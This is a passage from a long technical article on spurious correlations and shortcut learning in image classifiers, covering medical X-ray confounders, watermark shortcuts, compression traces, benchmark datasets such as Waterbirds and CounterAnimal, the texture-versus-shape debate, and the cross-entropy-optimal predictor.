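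Using a single hospital would not remove the problem. *RoentMod*, a study of chest X-rays, notes that images of intensive care patients look different from those of outpatients, and that the two groups have different rates of disease. Even the small marker for the patient's left side can reveal the setting. Age can also create a correlation between appearance and disease, since it affects how the X-ray looks and makes an enlarged heart more likely. Delzer and Bender report that networks analyzing tissue samples have "detected" cancer by relying on staining patterns specific to a particular laboratory or scanner.

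*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* recounts a 2024 study in which Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans, with moderate accuracy. The article mentions the case alongside chance associations, but a common cause seems more likely, because a chance pattern would not give even moderate accuracy on patients left out of training. Age, sex, body size or the clinic could each affect a knee X-ray and also correlate with what a patient eats. The study is a useful example because no one would mistake its result for a medical discovery. The result would be much harder to doubt if the network had predicted a plausible disease with the same accuracy for the same reason.

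### Traces that the label leaves behind

Treatment for a disease can show up in medical images. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays.

$$\text{collapsed lung} \rightarrow \text{chest drain} \rightarrow \text{tube in the X-ray}$$

*SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists chest drains as a documented example of a shortcut. Doctors use these drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a network that relies on the drain to detect the condition will find patients who have already been treated and may miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

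The subject of an ordinary photograph can affect how people take, mark and store it. The best-known case is PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers gathered its images automatically from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often carried a copyright watermark. Perhaps photographers at riding events hoped to sell their work.

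$$\text{horse} \rightarrow \text{photographer who marks pictures} \rightarrow \text{tag in the corner}$$

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on these pictures. One was a neural network already trained on other images. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises a picture by statistics of its small patches. Both had excellent test accuracy. The researchers calculated how much each pixel contributed to a decision. For a picture of a horse and rider, the neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the tag in the lower left corner.

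To check this, they edited the pictures. Removing the tag from horse pictures considerably weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, but it was distinctive of horses, so its presence was nearly decisive. Its absence was only weak evidence against a horse, and the classifier needed other evidence for the untagged pictures. An automatic grouping of the classifier's decisions revealed four strategies. Two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A third used the horse and rider, and a fourth used wooden hurdles and other signs of equestrian sport.

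The neural network relied on a different shortcut, which the researchers created while preparing the images. The network accepted only square images, so they added borders to the others to make them square. Aeroplane pictures mostly got plain blue borders, presumably because planes appear against the sky, and the network learned to use these borders to recognise aeroplanes.

$$\text{aeroplane} \rightarrow \text{picture with sky at its edges} \rightarrow \text{blue border after padding}$$

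When Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the borders differently, the network's output changed substantially. They had missed this shortcut when inspecting individual images by hand and found it only with the automatic grouping. The horse tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

The three kinds of diagram differ in whether the spurious feature adds information about the label once a network has recognised the core feature perfectly. If selection alone links cows and grass, and the animal's shape fully determines the label, grass adds none. A chest drain adds information because it shows that a doctor diagnosed a collapsed lung, which may be hard to see in the image. The hospital can also help with a doubtful X-ray because it indicates how common pneumonia is among the patients there. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* therefore concludes that ordinary training on enough data can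 still reach the ideal predictor in its selection model, but not in its models of a common cause or of a label that produces the feature.

### Compression and camera settings

Unlike watermarks and blue borders, some spurious patterns are normally invisible to people. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied such patterns in *Invisible Shortcuts*, including the traces of JPEG compression. JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail, to a degree set by a quality number. They can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which is called chroma subsampling. If people photograph or process one kind of object differently from another, these settings will correlate with the class label.

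The researchers first measured how closely the settings go with the labels in ImageNet. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the image counts for each combination of class and setting depart from those expected if class and setting were independent, $n$ is the number of images, and $k$ is the smaller of the number of classes and the number of settings. The result was 0.047 for the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for a larger version with about 21,000.

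Both figures are low, and part of each may be due to chance. Even if the settings are unrelated to the labels, this formula gives about 0.028 for 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and about 0.04 for the larger version, which has roughly 14 million images. Unless Stojnić and colleagues corrected for this, the real associations are weaker than the figures suggest, though the larger version would still have the stronger one. The researchers rely only on the comparison between the two.

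A network trained on ordinary ImageNet picks up traces of how images were compressed and resized. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict this processing from the internal features of a ResNet50, a common convolutional network. The classifier identified which of six compression levels an image had in 37.3% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing, and which of three degrees of resizing in 63.4%, compared with 33%.

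They also tested whether the traces interfere with recognition. For each test image, they looked up the most similar labelled images according to the network's features. In one version, images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. Accuracy differed between the two versions by 2.7 points for compression, and by 4.2 when they varied resizing instead, although the pictures showed the same objects.

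Networks trained on the larger ImageNet were consistently more sensitive than those trained on the smaller one. This is consistent with the stronger association in the larger set, but the two sets differ in many other ways, and some of the training procedures also differed. Stojnić and colleagues therefore created the association themselves.

Researchers combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two kinds of chroma subsampling into 22 settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. Cramér's V, which measures the association between class and setting, was roughly equal to $p$: about 0.1 at 10% and 0.8 at 80%. They trained a separate ResNet50 from scratch for each value of $p$.

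As $p$ increased, the networks' accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same scheme as their training images and fell on the original test images. About 45 classes share each compression setting, so the setting alone cannot identify a class, but at $p = 100\%$ it rules out the other 955 or so.

The drop on the original images was not noticeable for weak associations and grew as they became stronger. ImageNet's own value of 0.047 corresponds to a $p$ of only about 5%, so compression probably reduces an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images only slightly. The natural association still affects the network's features. When the researchers removed it by setting $p$ to zero, the features revealed almost nothing about compression, and less than those of a network trained on the untouched images.

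Vision transformers behaved like the ResNet50, and resizing images by class had the same kind of effect as compressing them by class. Networks trained with a strong compression pattern also revealed more about resizing, camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the labels. Apparently the networks had become sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general. Information about compression faded in the deeper layers of an ordinary ResNet50 but kept growing in those of one trained with a strong pattern.

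Camera settings are another possible source of spurious patterns. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million pictures with recorded camera settings from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between birds and kitchens. Photographers have good reasons for these choices. For example, they usually stand far from a football match, so they need a longer focal length.

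$$\text{football} \rightarrow \text{distant photographer} \rightarrow \text{long focal length}$$

The researchers then drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures each. The first was a random sample, with a Cramér's V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings. For the second, they took only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of settings, which raised the value to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered it to 0.166. They trained a network on each set to match pictures with their captions.

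The network trained on the most strongly linked set recognised objects worst and was most affected by camera differences. The one trained on the most weakly linked set recognised objects best and was usually least affected. Choosing different pictures changes more than the camera settings, so this is weaker evidence than the compression experiment, although the researchers found that the same topics were common in all three sets.

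Synthetic images may also contain traces of cameras and file processing. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. Stable Diffusion had probably learned to imitate the traces along with the objects.

### Datasets with a known pattern

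In an ordinary image dataset, nobody knows in advance which images contain a spurious feature, so researchers often use datasets that record both the label and the feature for each image. Three of these datasets appear in much of the literature.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by combining birds from one collection with backgrounds from another. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the link between bird and background comes from selection by design.

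CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to say whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is the person's sex. The association between the two arose unplanned from which celebrities are blond and which of their pictures entered the collection.

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether its digit was below five, then reversed the label for a random quarter of the images. They then coloured each digit red or green to match the resulting label, except in 20% of one half of the training images, 10% of the other half, and 90% of the test images.

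| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour agrees with label | about 42,500 | 85% |
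| | Colour disagrees with label | about 7,500 | 15% |

On Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background would match the labels of 95% of the training images. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour would match 85%, while one that reads every digit's shape perfectly would match only 75%, because of the reversed labels.

On CelebA, calling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right for 55% of images, while calling nobody blond would be right for 85%. Sex still helps a classifier that outputs probabilities, because 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are. The classifier can use sex when hair color is unclear, much as it might use the hospital where an X-ray was taken to help classify an unclear X-ray.

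These datasets fix the strength of the pattern, but Bacha and George (2025) varied it in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They took the dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10 and added a coloured square to the lower right corner of some of the dog pictures. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for each of 17 proportions of dogs with the square, between 0% and 100%. They then tested each network on dogs without the square and on ships with the square added.

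As the proportion of dogs with a square in the training images rose, the network soon began to mistake ships with a square for dogs. It continued to recognise dogs without a square until nearly all the dogs in the training images had one.

The proportions in the training set offer an explanation. Only dogs ever have a square there, so a square means "dog" with certainty whether 5% or 95% of the dogs have one. What a missing square means changes gradually. If a proportion $q$ of the dogs have the square and the three classes are equally large, the probability that a picture without one shows a dog is

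$$P(\text{dog} \mid \text{no square}) = \frac{1-q}{3-q}.$$

If a third of the training images show dogs and only dogs have squares, dogs make up 33% of the images without a square when no dog has one, 20% when half of them do, and 2.4% when 95% do. Unless every dog has a square, the network also has to learn what dogs look like to label the ones without it. The horse tags in PASCAL VOC resemble the low end of this range, where the spurious feature is rare but almost always indicates the correct class when it appears.

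Bacha and George also traced the mistakes back to the training images. For ships with a square, they identified the training images that had most pushed the network towards the wrong answer, and the most influential pixels in those images. As the proportion rose, more of those pixels lay inside the square.

A spurious feature can be as small as one pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image. They chose one position and colour for each class, so that the pixel would stand out as consistently as possible from the original images. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images labelled only 15.56% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training. The accuracy of two small vision transformers fell from 87% and 89% to about 18%.

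The altered training images still contained nearly all the original information. A network trained on the unaltered images labelled 99.52% of the altered ones correctly. When Wu and colleagues randomly moved the pixel changes to other images, the network trained on altered images gave the label associated with the pixel change in 72.43% of cases, whatever the rest of the picture showed.

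## Why an ordinary test set misses the problem, and which tests reveal it

If a collection is split at random, the validation and test sets contain the same spurious patterns as the training images, in about the same proportions. As Delzer and Bender point out, a classifier that relies on those patterns therefore remains accurate both when developers choose between networks and when they measure the final score.

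### How an average hides a weak group

Suppose that 95% of the test images belong to a majority group, on which a classifier is 99% accurate, and 5% belong to a minority group, on which it is 60% accurate. Its average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 99\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 97.05\%.$$

If the images it meets later have the reverse mix, the same classifier scores

$$0.05 \times 99\% + 0.95 \times 60\% = 61.95\%.$$

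A classifier with 97.05% accuracy on both groups would get the same test score and keep it whatever the mix.

Developers who compare classifiers by average accuracy also have little reason to prefer the one that does better on the minority group. Raising accuracy on that group from 60% to 80% adds only one point to the average, and a loss of just over one point on the majority group cancels that gain.

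*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives typical results for ordinary ERM training on Waterbirds and CelebA. It includes one set of results where group labels for the validation images were available for choosing which trained network to keep, and another where they weren't.

| Dataset | Group labels for choosing the network | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
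|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds | No | 83.5% | 66.4% |
| CelebA | Yes | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CelebA | No | 95.4% | 54.3% |

The 47.2% accuracy on CelebA's worst group is lower than a coin toss would get, since the task is only to decide whether the person is blond. If that group is blond men, who make up 0.9% of the training images, the errors on them lower average accuracy by less than half a percentage point on a test set with the same mix of groups. The two sets of results probably differ in more than the use of group labels, because those labels should not have lowered accuracy on CelebA's worst group.

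### Equal scores, different classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues note that a classifier could tell their pictures of stars and moons apart by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller, as well as by shape or position. All three rules work on test pictures from the same source, so no number of such pictures can show which rule a classifier uses. Counting would fail on a test set with objects of random sizes.

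D'Amour and others called this problem underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that score equally well on held-out images from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. The random starting weights can then determine which of these classifiers a developer gets.

For example, on Waterbirds, the first baseline in the table above has the same average accuracy, to one decimal place, as the fully trained network of Sagawa and colleagues, but the baseline's worst-group accuracy is 12.6 points higher.

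*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models by how much accuracy they lost on each class when the usual spurious cues were missing. The losses of any two models had an average correlation of 0.69, so one model's losses account for nearly half of the variation in another's ($0.69^2 \approx 0.48$). Models with different designs and training tend to have trouble with the same classes, so the losses probably depend a lot on the images and not only on chance.

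### Accuracy by group

The most direct test is to report accuracy separately for each group. This shows how large the weakness is and which images it affects, but someone has to suspect the spurious feature and label it first. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the benchmarks' spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, for example, labels for land and water would not reveal that a network relied on the lighting.

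Small groups also make accuracy estimates imprecise. A test set of 1,000 images with a 5% minority has only 50 minority images. If the true accuracy on that group is 60%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about seven points, which makes it hard to compare possible remedies.

### Removing or replacing the background

Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from animal research that they heard through personal communication. Rats in a maze seemed to tell subtly different colours apart, although rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and once the researchers controlled for smell, the apparent ability disappeared.

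The equivalent test for an image classifier is to change the background and leave the object alone. In 2020, Xiao and others made a widely used set of such pictures called ImageNet-9. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds taken either from pictures of the same class or from pictures of a random class. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy between them is better evidence of reliance on the background than a comparison with the untouched originals. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses these pictures and describes reliance on backgrounds and a bias towards texture as two prominent shortcomings of ImageNet classifiers.

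Another test is to show the classifier a scene without the object. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that gave the label "herd of grazing sheep" to a green, hilly landscape with no animals. This shows that scenery alone can produce such a label, but not how much the scenery affects the label when sheep are present.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) removed the background instead. It used a segmentation model to divide each picture into its objects, then classified each object separately, for instance after replacing everything else with grey. Accuracy reached 100% on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with misleading surroundings, and nearly that on Waterbirds and on ImageNet-9 pictures with random backgrounds. Networks that fail on these datasets can therefore often recognise the object when nothing else is visible.

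However, the program has to choose the right object to keep. One rule that Rubinstein and colleagues tried keeps the object for which the classifier gives the correct label the highest probability. Because this rule requires knowing the correct label, they used it to measure what the method could achieve and did not propose it for practical use. The rule also gives the classifier as many chances to be right as there are objects.

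In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to change the backgrounds of 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes. Each picture was redrawn with 20 kinds of background, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen. They tested these 33,000 pictures on CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original pictures. Some classes hardly changed, while others lost more than 50%, so an average over classes can hide a weakness just as an average over groups can. Part of the loss may come from the editing, which can also alter the object.

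*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to image regions already known to be spurious for a class. It lists examples in which one CLIP model's accuracy fell by 26 to 75 percentage points, in one case from 67.7% to zero. The examples were chosen for their spurious features, so they don't show how common such failures are. Noise is also unlike the network's training images, so it might lower accuracy somewhat even in a region the network normally ignores.

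### Images from a new source

Testing on images from a new source can expose spurious features that nobody has thought of. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the pneumonia network that relied on hospital marks did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals, and it could identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy.

The drawback of testing on images from a new source is that many things change at once. A new hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and doctors who apply the labels differently. Most of the drop in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, for example, came from how they selected the pictures. A drop is therefore a reason to look for a spurious feature, but it does not identify one. If accuracy does not drop, that is reassuring only about sources that differ from the training images in similar ways.

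### Heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tags by using heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. They can be made without group labels, images from a new source or a prior suspicion that the classifier relies on a spurious pattern.

Different methods can produce different heatmaps for the same decision. To compare the methods, researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels of each picture step by step and record the model's accuracy, which should fall quickly if those pixels matter to the decision. Agarwal and colleagues ran this test on CLIP with ImageNet pictures, replacing about 0.5% of the pixels with noise at each of 100 steps. The area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller for a more faithful map, was 0.18 for their method and between 0.25 and 0.41 for the others.

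The method groups neighbouring or similar patches of the picture, using CLIP's internal representations of them. It then blocks one group at a time inside the network and measures how much the match between picture and label weakens. Blocking a region this way avoids painting a black or blurred patch over it, which could itself affect the decision.

Even a faithful heatmap shows only where the useful pixels are. If it highlights a horse, the network may be using the animal's outline, the texture of its coat or traces of JPEG compression. Compression affects the whole picture, so there may be no suspicious region to notice. Looking at thousands of maps is also impractical. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps automatically, but Delzer and Bender found that this method struggles with complex features and very small minority groups.

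Editing the picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag, is a useful check on a heatmap. If adding a tag reverses the classifier's decision, the tag matters, regardless of what the heatmap shows. Delzer and Bender describe programs that automate this check by searching for the smallest change to a picture that would reverse the decision.

### The dispute over texture

Besides the background, a classifier can rely on an unintended property of the object itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and others, 2019) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and people on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, made using style transfer. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by shape and answered "cat", while the networks mostly went by texture and answered "elephant".

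Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the way this cue-conflict test was set up:

- The supposed texture also contained colours and pieces of outline. A network that recognised a small contour from an elephant would count as relying on texture.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's class.
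- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

They also object to making the two cues compete, because a network may classify a strange picture by the more conspicuous cue even if it depends more on the other cue in ordinary pictures. Instead, they weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

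To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they also shuffled a 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

The test used 800 pictures in 16 categories, and 20 people took part. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. Participants then chose from a list of written names instead of icons. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

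| Classifier | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
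| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

The 28% figure is strong evidence that texture alone is not enough. Shuffling the pieces left the measured texture unchanged, so a network that needed only texture should have performed well.

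The comparison between the 28% and the 80% is less convincing because the two changes were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both would still have lost more accuracy from the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits only weaken cues and that shuffling adds block-like structures. When they weakened two cues together, accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained and close to zero when only colour remained, but those experiments used the same kinds of edits.

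The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. If the texture in the 2019 pictures included small pieces of outline, a network that relied on local shape would have given the "texture" answer. Both results are consistent with a network that identifies objects from small details and relies less than people do on how those details fit together.

The experiments show that a change in training can reduce the weakness without a change in the network's design. With modern training, ResNet50's score on images with disrupted local shape rose from 28% to 62%. Modern training often includes altered images, and some of the alterations resemble those in the test, which may explain part of the gain.

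The features a network relies on also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s on five datasets each of ordinary photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. The networks relied most on shape for photographs, on colour for most medical images, and on texture for aerial and satellite images. Relying heavily on texture is not always a fault, because texture may be what a classifier should use to tell a field from a housing estate.

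### CLIP and unusual backgrounds

CLIP networks learn from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned web pictures, with no fixed list of labels. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "A photo of a flamingo", and CLIP picks the caption that matches best. CLIP can do this without training on the task, so its mistakes cannot come from spurious patterns in a small training set for that task, although web pictures also contain spurious patterns.

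*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested an OpenAI CLIP model on Waterbirds. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. It recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. The lowest figure, 70.1%, is close to the 72.6% worst-group accuracy that Bayat and colleagues report for a baseline network trained on Waterbirds itself. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that when CLIP had to choose between "spider" and "crab", it recognised only about 42% of spiders photographed against a beach.

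Wang, Lin and colleagues built a larger test, CounterAnimal, for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they labelled the pictures "easy" if they had the background with the highest accuracy and "hard" if they had the one with the lowest. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

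Choosing the backgrounds this way exaggerates the drop for the model used to choose them. Its accuracy fell by 30.2 points from easy to hard pictures, compared with 22 to 24 points for networks of the same design trained on other datasets. Still, accuracy fell by between 9 and 30 points for every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested. Larger networks and models trained on more carefully filtered data generally had smaller drops, but more training data alone did not necessarily help.

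CounterAnimal also gives a clear example of classifiers that look the same on one set of pictures and different on another.

| CLIP network and training data | Easy pictures | Hard pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% |

The easy scores differ by at most 0.3 points, while the hard scores differ by almost eight. Because these networks differ in design or training data, this case is broader than the one D'Amour and others described, in which a single training procedure can produce different classifiers.

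Wang and colleagues report that networks trained on ImageNet did better on the hard pictures than CLIP networks did. An ImageNet-trained vision transformer scored 85.0% on the easy pictures and 75.0% on the hard ones. A CLIP network of the same design had the same score on the easy pictures but fell to 70.6% on the hard ones. Earlier comparisons had favoured CLIP, but Wang and colleagues point out that those mostly used test sets designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. CounterAnimal has the opposite bias, because they chose its backgrounds based on a CLIP model's mistakes. Neither kind of test can show which training method makes networks rely less on spurious features in general.

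Wang and colleagues avoided this selection problem in another experiment by creating the spurious pattern themselves. They gave each of nine kinds of object its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures, then tested networks on pictures with other colours. Further training with CLIP's caption-matching method made the networks no more robust than ordinary supervised training did, even when the captions mentioned the background.

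Other comparisons are mixed. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) tested ten ways a picture can be unusual and found CLIP more robust than other ImageNet models on six, including texture and shape. CLIP followed about the same trend as the others on unusual backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse when a label was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing.

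### Are the backgrounds to blame?

Agarwal and colleagues dispute that CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds. The CLIP model they tested misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. They used heatmaps to sort these errors by whether the model relied mainly on the animal or on its surroundings, and attributed 6.23% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.26% of those on hard ones to the background. About 60% of errors over the whole dataset were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The animals in the easy and hard pictures also differed in pose and size.

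If the background percentages are shares of the errors, as the other figures suggest, background errors rose from about 2.0% of the easy pictures to 3.4% of the hard ones, which explains only about 1.4 points of a 14.5-point difference. The objection is serious, and the drops on CounterAnimal should not be read as a direct measure of reliance on backgrounds.

But the heatmaps may understate the influence of the background. Suppose a network uses an animal's markings to narrow it down to two similar species, then uses the vegetation to choose between them. Most of the heatmap could fall on the animal, and the mistake would look like a confusion between similar species, even though a different background would have prevented it. CLIP also lost 23.8 points on average on the researchers' own pictures with replaced backgrounds, which suggests a larger effect than the heatmaps do.

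### Chatbots that answer questions about pictures

Newer vision-language models combine an image network with a language model and can answer questions about a picture. Wang and colleagues tested an early one, LLaVA 1.5, on CounterAnimal with 20 possible labels per picture. Its accuracy was 40.1% on easy pictures and 30.1% on hard ones.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious patterns in a wider range of questions. In one example, a model shown a person with an umbrella in sunlight answers that it is raining. The researchers started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o classified 1,717 of those errors as due to spurious correlations, and human reviewers agreed in 194 of those cases.

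They then checked each case with generated pictures. For the umbrella question, they would produce ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. They kept a question if the misleading feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more, which left 124 questions. With only ten pictures of each kind, some of these drops will be due to chance. A model that is right 60% of the time with or without the feature would show a drop that large about one time in eight.

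None of the 15 models tested reached the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the 124 original questions. The best scored 37.9%. OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0%, compared with 85.5% on a random selection of questions from the same benchmarks.

Much of the below-chance performance comes from how the questions were selected. GPT-4o had answered every question wrongly, and each contained a tempting wrong answer. Models that make similar mistakes to GPT-4o will do badly on such a set even if they rarely fail in general. The 194 confirmed cases made up less than 2% of GPT-4o's errors, though this is probably an undercount because GPT-4o did the first round of sorting. The results show that these models share some misleading associations, but not how often those associations cause errors in ordinary use.

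Warning GPT-4o to watch for spurious features and describe them before answering raised its score on the 124 questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its score on ordinary questions fell by only about two points. Asking it to reason step by step without the warning raised its score to 25.0%.

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on generated pictures containing misleading features. Its score on questions about features not included in this training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its score on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that models may need shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. The model may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which was wrong throughout this training. That would be a new shortcut, and it would fail on ordinary pictures, where a person with an umbrella is often standing in the rain.

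The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Vision-language models have improved quickly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to how often current models make such mistakes.

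## When the spurious pattern lowers the average loss

Grass can help a classifier recognize a cow that is distant or half hidden, just as a chest drain can help it label an unclear X-ray. A classifier that uses such clues well has a lower expected loss than one that ignores them, and it keeps that advantage on new images from the same source.

### The predictor with the lowest cross-entropy

Suppose that a proportion $p$ of the images with some particular content $x$ carry the label "cow" and the rest carry the label "camel". If a classifier gives "cow" the probability $q$ for all of them, its average cross-entropy on these images is

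$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

The derivative, $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$. The second derivative is positive, so the loss has its minimum there. Any other value of $q$ adds

$$L(q) - L(p) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is positive whenever $q$ differs from $p$. The same holds for more than two labels. The predictor with the lowest expected loss therefore gives each label its true probability in the training distribution, conditional on everything in the image:

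$$p^*(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x).$$

The input includes the grass as well as the animal. A predictor that ignores the background has a higher average loss than the minimum if the background adds information about the label beyond what the animal's appearance provides. This result describes perfect training on unlimited data, so more images from the same source would bring a flexible network closer to the predictor that makes the best use of the background.

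### An unclear animal on a telling background

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of cows and camels. The photos are so poor that the visible part of the animal indicates the correct label in only 75% of the images, while the background indicates it in 90%. The two cues err independently, so cows that look like camels are no more likely than other cows to be standing on sand.

For independent cues, the evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale. Write $o$ for the animal's appearance and $b$ for the background:

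$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid o, b)}{P(\text{camel} \mid o, b)} = \ln\frac{P(o \mid \text{cow})}{P(o \mid \text{camel})} + \ln\frac{P(b \mid \text{cow})}{P(b \mid \text{camel})}.$$

An animal that looks like a cow adds $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$ to the log-odds of "cow", and grass adds $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, which is twice as much. If both point to "cow", the sum is $\ln 27$, a probability of 27/28 or about 96%. When the two disagree, the best predictor always chooses the class that the background indicates. If the animal looks like a cow but stands on sand, the sum is $\ln 3 - \ln 9 = -\ln 3$, so the predictor gives "camel" a probability of 75%.

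| In 1,000 images | Number | Probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 675 | 96.4% |
| Only the background right | 225 | 75% |
| Only the animal's appearance right | 75 | 25% |
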